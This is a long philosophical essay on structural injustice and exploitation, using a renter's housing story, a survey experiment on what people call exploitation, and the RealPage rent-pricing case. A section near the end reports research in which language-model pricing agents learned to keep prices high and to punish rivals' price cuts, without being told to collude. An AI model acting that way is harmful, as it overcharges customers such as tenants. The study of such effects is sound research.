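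To see whether someone has to benefit, imagine a city where an outdated fire rule keeps hundreds of safe apartments empty. Their owners lose rent and the city loses taxes. Other landlords would normally profit from the shortage, but the city also caps rents, so they can't charge more. Nobody gains from the rule or thinks they do, and Sandy still has nowhere to live.

The rule does not oppress Sandy on Cudd's account, though it might on Young's, because homeowners are still better off than she is even if the rule does nothing for them. But that reading makes the need for a privileged group almost trivial, since any society that holds down one group has others that it does not hold down. If oppression means the unjust and systematic holding down of a group, Sandy's complaint seems just as good in this city as in one where landlords get rich from the shortage. She needs people to compare herself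 with, but nobody has to gain from her exclusion, whereas a charge of exploitation would make no sense here.

### Whether someone could have prevented it

McKeown thinks Young makes the housing market look more impersonal than it is. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, she argues that Young pays too little attention to power, partly because Young holds that structures exist only in what people do. In McKeown's view, a landlord has power over a tenant before either of them acts, because the law lets him sell the building and courts and police will enforce his rights.

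She explains this with an example from Thomas Wartenberg. A teacher who grades students has the power to make them try to please her only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. A landlord's power also depends on other people, so tenants can try to win over those who support him, form a union, or press for public housing as an alternative. But doing any of this now may be risky for Sandy, because a landlord could describe her as a difficult tenant when she needs a reference.

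McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- It is pure if nobody intends or can foresee the injustice and no agent is able to remedy it.
- It is avoidable if the injustice is foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to do so.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit.

Her example of the deliberate kind is sweatshop labour, which she thinks multinational companies work to preserve. Climate change might be a pure case, because stopping it may require a different economic system.

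She considers the lack of housing avoidable, citing Matthew Desmond's 2016 study of evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 percent of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10 percent of tenants. A South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families.

This is good evidence that cities can avoid many evictions, but weaker evidence that they can avoid a shortage. If there are 95 apartments for 100 families, a lawyer can help one family keep its home, but five families will still have none. Vouchers could push rents up if nobody builds more apartments. Barry and Ferracioli mention that governments can increase the number of available homes by investing in social housing and by stopping investors from leaving properties empty. They think Sandy's situation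 is largely the result of bad decisions by politicians and the people who supported them. In the end, though, a loan for the deposit would have been enough for Sandy to move in.

McKeown counts landlords among those who could change the situation, since they could charge less and evict fewer people. They often have more freedom to act than a garment factory owner, who would lose his orders if he alone paid a fair wage. But a landlord who lowers his rent mostly helps his own tenants and does not add homes. Governments are more clearly answerable for the shortage, because they decide what people may build, how much public housing to provide and when the police will carry out an eviction.

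If homeowners blocked new apartments to keep prices high, the injustice would be deliberate. They would be to blame for more than failing to help, and they would profit from a shortage they helped cause. In Sandy's story, no homeowners do this, and no landlords coordinate, for example by using shared software to set their rents.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft 2026) applies Young's forms of oppression to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Branford and Kraft find all of them there except violence, which they think benchmarks promote only indirectly. For instance, researchers at small laboratories work to improve scores on tests that rich companies help to shape, and those companies are best placed to profit from the improvements. People who work on less widely used languages get little recognition. Most of those involved mean well, but the companies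 have the power to change the system, so Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable. They acknowledge that highly trained researchers complicate Young's idea of powerlessness, which she contrasted with the position of professionals. These researchers are probably not powerless in anything like the way a sales clerk is, but the companies could still have the power to make the tests fairer.

### Responsibility without blame

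Young thinks people can have a responsibility to do something about a shortage even if no one is to blame for it, and that denying this rests on too narrow an idea of responsibility. Usually we hold people responsible for a harm by showing that they caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Young calls this the liability model. She also includes strict liability in it, where the law holds people liable for harms they did not intend or could not control. She wants to keep this model for discrimination, neglect and other individual wrongs.

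For structural injustice, Iris Marion Young adds a second kind of responsibility, which she calls political responsibility. People whose participation helps produce an unjust structure share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. She later called this the social connection model. Unlike liability, this responsibility mainly concerns the future, and it applies to harm that comes from the normal rules rather than from someone breaking them. People have considerable freedom to decide what to do about it, but they usually have to act with others, because a single home buyer can't change a housing market.

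An obvious worry is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young suggests that people consider four things when deciding where to put their efforts:

- **Connection:** whether their own actions contribute to the injustice, as home buyers' choices contribute to high prices.
- **Power:** how much they can influence it. A zoning official can do more than a tenant.
- **Privilege:** whether they benefit from the structure. Affluent buyers have a special responsibility because they can adapt to change without serious hardship.
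- **Interest:** whether they would gain or lose from reform.

The point about privilege differs from the "beneficiary pays" principle, which could require the fortunate son to give up money that came from the domestic worker. Young thinks affluent buyers should help Sandy because they can do so without great hardship, not because they owe her a refund. The last point means that Sandy shares the responsibility too, since she has a strong interest in reform and probably knows more than most officials about what it is like to look for a cheap apartment. Young means only that tenants should help change the system, and often lead the effort, not that they are to blame for it, which would sound cruel.

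Barry and Ferracioli reject both Young's criticism of liability and her alternative. They deny that holding one person liable excuses others. If Alice and Helen each light a fire, and the fires join and burn down Tony's house, both are liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. Similarly, a factory owner's responsibility for dangerous working conditions does not excuse the companies that press him for lower prices. Barry and Ferracioli would extend liability to everyone who helps to sustain unjust rules, can find out how to improve them and can act without great sacrifice. On that view, many comfortable homeowners could be liable for Sandy's situation.

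They also argue that Young's own model excuses people who fail to act. Suppose a mayor could build enough cheap homes but does nothing for twenty years. If responsibility concerns only the future, she then has no more reason to act than a new mayor with the same powers would have, and nobody is held responsible for having ignored the shortage. This seems unfair to people who did their share, and it gives the mayor little incentive to act sooner.

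This objection is serious, but it does not affect everyone who has done wrong. Young still blames the landlord who discriminates and the bank that refuses loans to a whole neighbourhood. Only people who broke no rule and did nothing to help seem to escape blame. Bascara reports that Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, argues that if people have a responsibility to change unjust institutions, they are to blame when they fail to carry it out. Barry and Ferracioli reply that such a change would bring Young's view much closer to the liability model.

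It would, but we could still blame the mayor for twenty years of neglect without claiming that she made Sandy homeless. Her neglect might be a reason to vote her out, or to expect more from her now than from other people, but not to treat her like someone who had illegally evicted Sandy.

Young also avoided blame for a practical reason: she thought that people who feel accused usually defend themselves or look for someone else to accuse, when they need to work together. Barry and Ferracioli point to the campaign against sweatshops, where blaming companies such as Nike seems to have encouraged ordinary customers to get involved. Both may be right about different cases, because Nike's customers could see the company's name on their shoes, while a housing shortage has no comparable brand to protest against.

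A paper presented at a philosophy conference in July 2026, AAP (2026), proposes replacing Young's contrast between looking forward and looking back. It describes political responsibility as a set of "duties of superintendence", which require citizens and institutions to monitor, evaluate and manage social systems in the light of justice. This could answer the complaint about clean slates, because these duties apply all the time, so people may already have neglected them. A housing department that never checked whether people on low wages could find homes would have failed in this duty years before Sandy's landlord sold the building.

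## An experiment on what people call exploitation

Much of the argument so far has relied on what it seems natural to say. It seems strange to say that anybody exploits a man whom no employer will hire, but easy to say that a passer-by exploits a woman when he charges her a million euros to get her out of a pit. But philosophers pick these cases, and many of them combine several suspicious features. The passer-by asks far more than a fair price, has the woman in his power and finds her in desperate need. Vrousalis thinks his power over her makes this exploitation. In *Exploitation as Domination?* (2025), Ferguson and Veneziani reply that the case can't show this, because coercion, unfairness or the lack of a voluntary choice could also plausibly explain what is wrong with it.

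One way to separate such features is to vary them across many versions of a simple story and ask a lot of people about those versions. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues did this in *What exploitation is* with about 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public. The paper is forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*, and the researchers published a summary in April 2026.

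### Thirty-one stories about mugs

The researchers made the design public before they collected any data. *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2022) describes 31 short scenarios about people who make, buy and sell mugs. Mugs are presumably a good choice because few people have strong feelings about them, whereas they might about sweatshops. The scenarios differ in three main factors and four subsidiary ones, most of which correspond to an account of exploitation from earlier sections.

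| Factor | What varies | Who gives it an important place |
|---|---|---|
| Power (main) | Whether someone openly uses power over the other side | Vrousalis |
| Inequality (main) | Whether one side gains more | Valdman |
| Relational (main) | Probably whether the parties deal with each other | Most transactional accounts |
| Luck | Whether good or bad luck lies behind the situation | Roemer |
| Basic needs | Whether someone's needs remain unmet | Sample |
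| Unjust source of power | Whether the power comes from an injustice | Steiner |
| Disrespect | Whether someone has a disrespectful attitude | Wood |

Participants first read two control scenarios, then eight chosen at random from the other 29. After each, they answered the question "how exploitative is this scenario in your opinion?" on a slider from 0 (not at all) to 100 (maximally). Philosophers could then rate ten more. The researchers collected over 23,000 ratings. If members of the public gave ten each, philosophers gave about 8,000, an average of 14 to 15 each, which means that many philosophers must have chosen to continue. Scenarios other than the controls received roughly 650 ratings each on average.

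The philosophers, who included graduate students, were volunteers. The team emailed about 2,600 members of highly ranked departments and advertised on philosophy blogs and a mailing list. For example, *Guest Post* (Ronzoni 2022) invited readers of the blog Crooked Timber to take part for a chance to win a $200 voucher. People who answer an advertisement for a survey on exploitation may care about the subject more than most philosophers do. The public sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and most of them were in Britain and the United States. The results may not hold in countries with many garment factories, or in languages whose nearest word for exploitation covers different cases.

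### Unequal gain and power together

When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of people chose "not at all exploitative". This is some evidence against the suspicion, sometimes raised by critics, that people who dislike markets call any market dealing exploitative.

Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other, and also when one side had a monopoly. They rose most when the side with the monopoly also gained more, and this rise was larger than the other two combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average rating is 5 for a fair deal, 20 with unequal gains alone and 25 with a monopoly alone. The separate rises are 15 and 20, so if the two effects added up, a deal with both would score 40. A score of 60 would mean that each factor increases the effect of the other.

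In their abstract, Ferguson and colleagues call the joint effect "significantly greater" than the sum, which means chance is unlikely to explain the difference. They don't give average ratings there, and with so many ratings, a statistically significant difference could still be fairly small.

The pattern is informative even without the numbers, because simple theories of exploitation predict different ones. The first four rows below use invented scores.

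| | Neither | Unequal gain only | Power only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unequal gain matters | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Only power matters | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Each matters separately | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Exploitation requires both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| What the study found | Mostly 0 | Higher | Higher | Higher than the two rises combined |

The answers fall between the third and fourth rows. People treat unequal gain alone, or power alone, as somewhat exploitative, but they react much more strongly to someone who has power and profits from it.

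In their summary, the researchers say that this challenges theories on which exploitation is purely about distribution or purely about domination. That seems right about ordinary use, but it is less damaging to Vrousalis than it may sound, because his definition requires both power and gain, so he would expect a large jump in ratings when they come together. The rise in ratings for unequal gains alone fits his view less well. He could reply that people suspected some hidden power behind the unequal gains, or used the low end of the slider for deals that were merely unfair. The researchers also say in the abstract that the design "does not test existing theories", only the features from which philosophers build them.

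### Injustice, luck and disrespect

People judged exploitation to be especially severe when the stronger side's power came from an injustice. Bad luck mattered much less, but a monopoly raised the severity ratings by itself. The effect of injustice gives only limited support to Steiner's view that exploitation depends on an earlier injustice, because an injustice can make exploitation worse without being necessary for it.

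Disrespectful attitudes, such as rudeness or contempt, also had a much weaker effect. This is little evidence against Wood's account, because the use of someone's vulnerability that he considers degrading can be polite. The elderly man who underpays his domestic worker, for example, could be charming to her.

The finding is more relevant to blame. If the stronger party's feelings about the weaker one hardly affect the ratings, people may be willing to call an arrangement exploitative without first deciding that someone involved is a bad person. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because a buyer can respect a seller and still know that the price is unfair. Ferguson's own two-factor account also depends on what exploiters believe about their gains, not on whether they respect the other party.

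Philosophers and the public mostly agreed about what counts as exploitation. Philosophers gave slightly more weight to power, and the public gave more to unequal outcomes and disrespect. The researchers added the public sample a year after the original survey and called the comparison exploratory because they had registered no hypotheses about it. Still, the agreement makes it less likely that philosophers had been arguing about a technical notion of their own.

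People on the left and right also seem to have much the same idea of what exploitation is, according to *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, which the researchers wrote for the American socialist magazine Jacobin in August 2026. The researchers call this a vindication of the left's "structural critique of economic relations".

This claim is stronger than the results support. The paper's own description of the shared idea is that one party unjustly uses power to gain at another's expense, which is close to the ordinary transactional picture, in which an agent takes from someone. People on the right and the left could both accept that description. Someone on the right could still deny that most employers have such power, and someone on the left would still have to show that a whole economy can exploit people when no particular party uses its power over them.

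### Whether the parties have to deal with each other

One of the three main factors, labelled "relational" in Ferguson's registration, is the most relevant to harms without a perpetrator. Neither the abstract nor the researchers' summary gives a result for it.

The registration's outline of the design does not define exploitation, but it says that one aim was to find out whether people see exploitation as purely a matter of distribution or think it requires something more. The scenarios cover making mugs as well as trading them, so some may concern people who never trade with each other, such as two potters in neighboring valleys, one of whom earns five times as much as the other. If people rated such a case near 0 but gave a high rating to the same inequality between a buyer and a seller, then whether the two parties deal with each other would be important to how people use the word.

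"Relational" can also mean something much weaker. *Exploitation: theory and empirics* (2025), by Girardi, Grau and colleagues including Veneziani, requires only that there be an exploiter whenever someone is exploited, and vice versa. This rules out exploited farmers without exploiters, as in the automated corn economy, but it doesn't require the two to have met. On the definition the paper supports, people are exploited if their share of an economy's labour is larger than their share of its income. By that measure, slightly more than 75 percent of Americans were exploited throughout 1975–2022, though most of them could not have named an exploiter.

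It would help to know whether ordinary speakers apply the word "exploitation" as broadly as some philosophers do. In *Moderate Structural Exploitation* (2025), Ferguson and Lavender McKittrick-Sweitzer start from an intuition they take to be common, that shoppers participate in exploiting sweatshop workers they never deal with directly. They think existing structural accounts handle this badly. Some describe inequalities across a whole economy but leave out how particular people are connected, while others include the connections but set too strict a standard for who counts as an exploiter. Their own account is meant to fall between the two. There would be less need for that account if most people did not share the intuition about shoppers.

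Even a clear result for the relational factor would leave part of the question open, because people can deal with someone without taking anything from them. A buyer who pays a price fixed by law, for example, deals with the seller but has not driven a hard bargain. The registration describes the power factor as the "explicit exercise" of power, so in the stories that probably received the highest ratings, somebody was using power and profiting from it. The published results do not show how people judge cases where someone benefits without anyone taking anything.

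### What the use of a word can settle

Ordinary use matters because philosophers test their definitions against it. If a definition implies that every bus passenger is an exploiter, they usually take that as a reason to change the definition. Ordinary use also matters in practice where exploitation is a legal term. Article 603-bis of the Italian Criminal Code, which Girardi and colleagues mention, makes some exploitation of workers a crime, and people need to understand what such a law forbids.

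But common usage can miss something important. A survey in 1950, before social movements broadened the word "oppression", might well have found that most people thought oppression needed an oppressor. Although that finding would have described their usage correctly, it would have been a poor reason to reject what the movements were pointing out. The same could be true of exploitation now.

People may also call a deal exploitative without thinking it very wrong, or accept a deal that fits their own idea of exploitation. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, describes a 2025 study by Le Pargneux and Cushman about a joint business deal between Brian and George. Brian had more potential partners and so a stronger bargaining position. People thought it morally appropriate for him to put in less effort than George for the same benefit. This is hard to reconcile with the mug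 experiment, in which people reacted most strongly to an advantage in power combined with an unequal gain. Perhaps people distinguish between having better options and having a monopoly, or perhaps they are more critical when a question contains the word "exploitative".

The researchers have started to study this themselves. In October 2026, Bauer (2026) posted their invitation to a new survey that asks philosophers how morally wrong exploitative relations are and how exploitation affects people's wellbeing.

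### Stories in which nobody takes anything

A further set of mug stories could test the missing case. Suppose potters from the hill villages sell mugs in a town where a fair price is £6. In every story except the control, they get only £3 a mug. In all but one of these £3 stories, the cause is an old law. The people who wrote it are long dead, and nobody in the story can change it or pay the potters extra.

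| Story | What happens to the other £3 | Does the gain come from the potters? | Do they deal with those who gain? | Does anyone take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The potters keep it | No gain | No | No |
| Hard Bargain | The only buyer insists on paying £3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed Price | The law sets the price at £3, and buyers save the rest | Yes | Yes | Arguably not |
| Levy | Visitors pay £6, and the law sends half to householders who never meet the potters | Yes | No | No |
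| Legacy | The law makes the potters throw it into the sea, while householders inherit the same sum from a stranger | No | No | No |
| Waste | The law makes the potters throw it into the sea | No gain | No | No |

The potters lose the same amount in each case, so differences in the ratings could not be due to the size of the loss. A sharp fall from Hard Bargain to Fixed Price would suggest that people think exploitation requires someone who sets the terms. If ratings stayed high for Fixed Price but fell for Levy, people's judgments would depend on the dealing. If ratings stayed high for Levy but fell for Legacy, ordinary speakers would be closer to the defenders of structural exploitation, since they would call it exploitation when a gain comes from the potters even though nobody takes it. High ratings for Waste would mean that many people use "exploitative" for almost any injustice.

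Each person should rate only one story, because reading several versions draws attention to whatever has changed. They should rate how oppressive it is as well as how exploitative, since someone with only one slider may use it to express general disapproval. They could also be asked separately whether anybody exploits the potters, and if so who. The original question was about the scenario as a whole, and a person might call the Levy exploitative while denying that any householder is an exploiter.

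Some participants will probably imagine a villain anyway, such as a council that secretly likes the law. Researchers would therefore need to ask whether anyone in the story chose to make the potters poorer, and compare the ratings of participants who answered yes with those of participants who answered no.

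## Rents set by pricing software

The landlords in Sandy's story don't coordinate their rents, but in many American cities, competing landlords have set rents with the same software. The main provider is RealPage, a Texas company. Its programs use market data to recommend a rent for each apartment, which the landlord can accept or override. The White House Council of Economic Advisers reported in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords used this software for nearly one in four apartments in buildings with five or more units.

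Pricing software need not harm tenants. It could, for instance, help a landlord notice sooner that demand has fallen and lower the rent. The problem arises when it recommends rents to many competing landlords as if they were a single landlord.

Suppose a landlord lets 100 apartments at $1,500 a month and would profit from charging $1,600 only if his competitors raised their rents too. If he alone raises the rent, 10 tenants move to his competitors and his monthly income falls from $150,000 to $144,000. If every landlord in the area raises the rent, tenants have fewer places to go, so only 3 of his tenants leave and his income rises to $155,200.

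### The case against RealPage

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, it alleged that the software relied on nonpublic information from competing landlords, that some of its features limited rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information. According to the complaint, the company also pressed landlords to turn on automatic acceptance of the software's recommendations, and a landlord who wanted to reject one had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan.

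RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing (*Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). It agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data when recommending rents, and to train its models on that data only when it is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to redesign the features that limited rent decreases and to accept a court-appointed monitor. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

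A group of states argues that the federal settlement does not resolve their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Several large landlords have settled with the government, including Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units according to Courthouse News. Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Citing a filing of 15 October 2026, Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements in the renters' case. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

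Existing law covers some of this conduct. In a 2024 brief, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued that the ban on price-fixing applies even when an algorithm sets the price or only recommends one. San Francisco went further in 2024 by banning software that sets rents from competitors' nonpublic data, and in 2025 New York became the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* proposes a similar ban for Chicago and a public register of landlords and rents.

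### How much tenants paid

In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordinated pricing cost the average tenant in an apartment priced by the software $70 a month, or 4 percent of the rent. The total for 2023 was about $3.8 billion. The renters' settlement fund covers leases over about seven years and is less than a tenth of that one-year total.

To reach the estimate, the council's economists first worked out how strongly renters would react if rents rose together in all the apartments that share a program. From this they calculated how far above cost rents would be if the program maximised the landlords' combined profit. They then did the same calculation for buildings that set rents independently, and took the difference.

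The method assumes that landlords' rents reflect coordination. The council bases this assumption on work by researchers at the Wharton School, who tested rent and occupancy data and found support for it. The $70 therefore estimates how much coordination would cost tenants and is not separate evidence that it happened. The data describe whole metropolitan areas, so they cannot show what a particular tenant overpaid. Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reports RealPage's complaint that the council had never contacted the company.

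The council thinks the total is probably too low because it leaves out landlords who do not use the software. When their competitors raise rents, more people want their apartments, so they can charge more too.

### High prices without an agreement

According to the government, competing firms knowingly shared data through one provider. Prices could also stay high if each firm used its own program and the programs interacted only through the prices they set.

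Economists often study this possibility in a simple market with two firms, whose similar products each cost 1 to make. If the firms cared only about the current round of sales, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, the standard formula for demand gives these profits per round:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
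|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| First firm charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both firms charge 1.92, the first can gain 7 by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the second firm responds by charging 1.47 in the next round, the first can do no better than match that price and earn 22. Its total over the two rounds is then 63, compared with 68 if it had kept its price at 1.92. Economists call the second firm's response a punishment. If each firm expects to be punished for undercutting the other, neither has a reason to do it, and customers keep paying 1.92.

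Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, an old and simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge after each recent combination of prices. After every round, it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

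new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available in the next round)

Here α determines how fast new results replace old ones, and δ determines how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries another at random.

For each set of parameters, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled. The programs started with no information about the market, were not instructed to collude and could not communicate. They typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but much more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This pattern is important evidence that punishment kept prices high, because high prices alone might have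 meant only that the programs had failed to learn. With three or four firms, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

The main doubt about these simulations was the programs' speed, because they typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 300,000 rounds would take over 800 years. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, but few businesses would put up with the early losses.

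### Experiments with language models

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pricing agents based on GPT-4 into essentially the same two-firm market. In each round, an agent received the recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote down plans for the next round and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

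The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. In one they repeated that profit was the goal, and in the other they pointed out that lower prices usually bring more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but they rose further with the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. Few business owners would expect such a small change in wording to matter so much.

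To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the plans alone, since a model's written reasons may have little influence on its output. They report in an August 2026 version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

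In later experiments, the effect depended heavily on which agents were competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the goals, information and number of agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
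| One patient agent and one that seeks immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The result for unequal data fits the punishment explanation, because an agent that can't detect a rival's price cut can't respond to it. Keppo and colleagues think the result supports the Justice Department's decision to target data sharing in the RealPage case.

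In October 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues reported a similar result in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, for a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that received only summaries, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. The information an agent received affected prices more than the form of its answer did. In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price by a step after each sale and lowered it whenever it failed to sell. The agent matched every increase, and both reached the highest permitted price in round 21.

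None of this shows that independent programs have raised anyone's rent. Most cities have far more than five landlords, although only a few may have a suitable apartment near a particular tenant's job. A shared provider can coordinate hundreds of landlords without relying on each to notice and punish the others' price cuts. So far, most of the evidence about actual rents concerns shared providers, while researchers have studied independent programs mostly in laboratories.

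### Who takes the extra rent

In both situations, landlords' gain comes from tenants. This gain is easier to trace than the gain from cheap shirts because tenants pay landlords directly under a lease. The rents are also unfair by Wertheimer's standard, the competitive market price.

But the standard may be too generous to landlords. In a city without enough homes, a competitive rent can still be more than many people can afford. An extra 4 percent explains little of Sandy's trouble, and the Council of Economic Advisers itself names the housing shortage as the root cause of high costs.

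Every landlord who charges the higher rent takes the extra money, in the sense of collecting what a fair deal would have left with the tenant. If taking instead means deciding to charge an unfair price, it matters whether the landlords coordinated. If the government's allegations are true, people at RealPage and at the larger landlords arranged for competitors to price together and are to blame for it. If the landlords used independent programs, each may have asked its program only for the most profitable price, perhaps without anyone knowing that it would be above the competitive level.

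Still, each owner did ask for the most profitable price. The elderly man who underpaid his domestic worker also wanted only the best deal for himself, and saying that a program had worked out her wage would not have excused him. But he could see that he was paying her very little, while an owner given a recommended rent of $1,600 can't tell whether a competitive market would have set it at $1,530.

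Accounts based on domination have some difficulty with a single small landlord, who has little power over a tenant as long as others offer similar apartments at lower rents. Coordination removes those alternatives. According to the council, small landlords who coordinate can act like "a single dominant landlord". They resemble Vrousalis's three thugs, who can overpower their victim only together. Independent programs can produce similar power, but it is hard to say who has it. Vrousalis's prison guards all know that the others will enforce their common interest, while the owners of the programs may not know that any enforcement is happening.

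### A landlord who only follows the software

Suppose a woman owns ten apartments and lets the software set the rents automatically. She thinks it only predicts demand, but it prices her apartments together with her competitors', and each of her tenants pays $70 a month too much.

The landlord signs the leases, collects the rent and can refuse to renew, unlike the fortunate son, who received money from a deal he had no part in. She is more like the buyer who mistook a poor man for a millionaire and paid him too little for his coat. If people can exploit without intending to, as Vrousalis and Steiner think, she may be exploiting her tenants. On Ferguson's two-factor account, she is exploiting them only if she is to blame for not knowing that her gains wrong them.

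Then she reads about the lawsuit and learns how the software works. If she carries on as before, she is now plainly to blame. On Ferguson's account, she also becomes an exploiter at that moment, although her tenants pay the same rent as the month before. It seems more natural to say that she was taking unfair advantage of them all along and has now lost her excuse. Her tenants could reasonably want the extra money back for both periods, even if they would resent only what she did after she learned how the software worked.

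The landlord also has more freedom than the garment factory owner. If she charges $70 less than her competitors, she gets less money per apartment but will have no trouble filling her apartments. If overriding the software is tedious, she can stop using it.

It is less clear how much she ought to have known before reading about the case. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2022 that RealPage was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour. A large property company with lawyers could hardly have missed this, but a landlord with ten apartments easily might have. A company that shared its data and went to the meetings would have even less excuse. If it and its competitors relied on each other to follow the same recommendations, they may have been acting together, much as the father and son did at home.

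With independent programs, an owner may never learn the relevant facts. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is hard to detect from market outcomes. Reading the program's instructions would not be enough either, since Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can produce high or competitive prices depending on how a firm sets it up. But an owner can also choose not to find out, and the law may not excuse this. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." As experiments like these become better known, fewer firms will be able to claim that they did not expect the result.

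### Small losses to many people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) examine a related problem, the use of AI to collect people's data and shape their behaviour, for example with targeted advertisements. They distinguish interactional objections, which concern wrongs done to individuals in particular dealings, from structural objections, which concern the arrangements those dealings add up to, including effects that are minor for each person but serious in total.

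Benn and Lazar doubt that internet companies generally exploit individual users, because one person's data is almost worthless and the person gets free services in return. They compare the data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle whose pieces belong to millions of people. Many of the pieces are duplicates, so a collector doesn't need to buy from any particular owner, and assembling a full set still takes a lot of work. It is not obvious that the collector exploits someone by paying little for a single piece.

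Benn and Lazar find the charge of exploitation much more plausible when they consider users as a group. Together, users are essential to the result, but companies get most of the wealth, knowledge and power it brings. Users agree to such terms because they can't bargain together and don't know what their data is worth in total.

Rents differ from data because an individual tenant can lose a substantial amount. An extra $70 a month comes to $840 a year, which is a serious loss for someone on a low wage. The two cases are more alike where the increase is small, as it may be in buildings whose landlords do not use the software. If 20 million households each paid $5 a month more, none would lose much, but together they would lose $1.2 billion a year. Few would sue over $60, and most would never notice. A class action like the renters' suit addresses part of this problem by letting many people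 with modest losses bring one claim.

Benn and Lazar's argument gives only limited support to the idea of exploitation without a perpetrator. By their definition, an exploiter intentionally takes advantage of an inequality in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would otherwise refuse. In their structural version, the victims are scattered, but they face companies that understand the value of the data and can act on it. RealPage and its largest customers could meet this definition if the allegations are true, but owners of independent programs who know nothing about the effect on prices would not.

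### An old wrong with new tools

Digital technology can contribute to exploitation in two ways. It can extend a relationship in which exploitation was already common, as when an app doesn't pay drivers for the time they spend waiting for passengers. It can also make an ordinary relationship exploitative by giving one side an advantage it never had. A shop that estimates the most each customer would pay, and charges that amount, can take advantage of people's needs in a way that a shop with one price for everyone cannot. Customers may not know that others pay less.

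The case of competing landlords sharing a pricing-software provider, as the government describes it, is best understood as ordinary exploitation with a new tool. Landlords had power over tenants long before the software existed, and price-fixing agreements are much older than computers. If competing landlords had met every month to agree on rents, it would take no new theory to say that they were taking unfair advantage of their tenants. Sending their data to a company that recommends the rents does not change much. Blame is hard to divide because many people took part and some knew less than others, but there were still exploiters among them.

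The same result may now be possible without a meeting or a shared provider. The case for calling this a structural harm is strongest when firms first start using such programs and have no good reason to expect high prices. Tenants would lose just as much as under a cartel, but nobody would have planned it. Even then, the landlords who sign the leases and collect the rent would benefit, so on the broader view of taking they could still be exploiting their tenants by accident.

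The two views also suggest different remedies. Allen Wood distinguishes restraining exploiters from giving their victims better alternatives. The RealPage settlement restrains a company, which courts can do only when they can identify someone to restrain. If the laboratory results carry over to real markets, limiting the data that pricing programs receive might work whether or not their owners intend anything. Building more apartments would help tenants turn down high rents in either case.

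A landlord who has never used pricing software is a hard case for both views. He sees that rents for similar apartments nearby have gone up by $50 and raises his own by the same amount. He has shared no data and joined no agreement, but part of his gain still comes from other landlords' coordination, and his tenants pay it to him. If collecting an unfair gain from someone under a contract is enough for exploitation, he exploits his tenants. If exploitation also requires that he be able to tell the gain is unfair, he is an innocent beneficiary, at least until he learns why rents went up.

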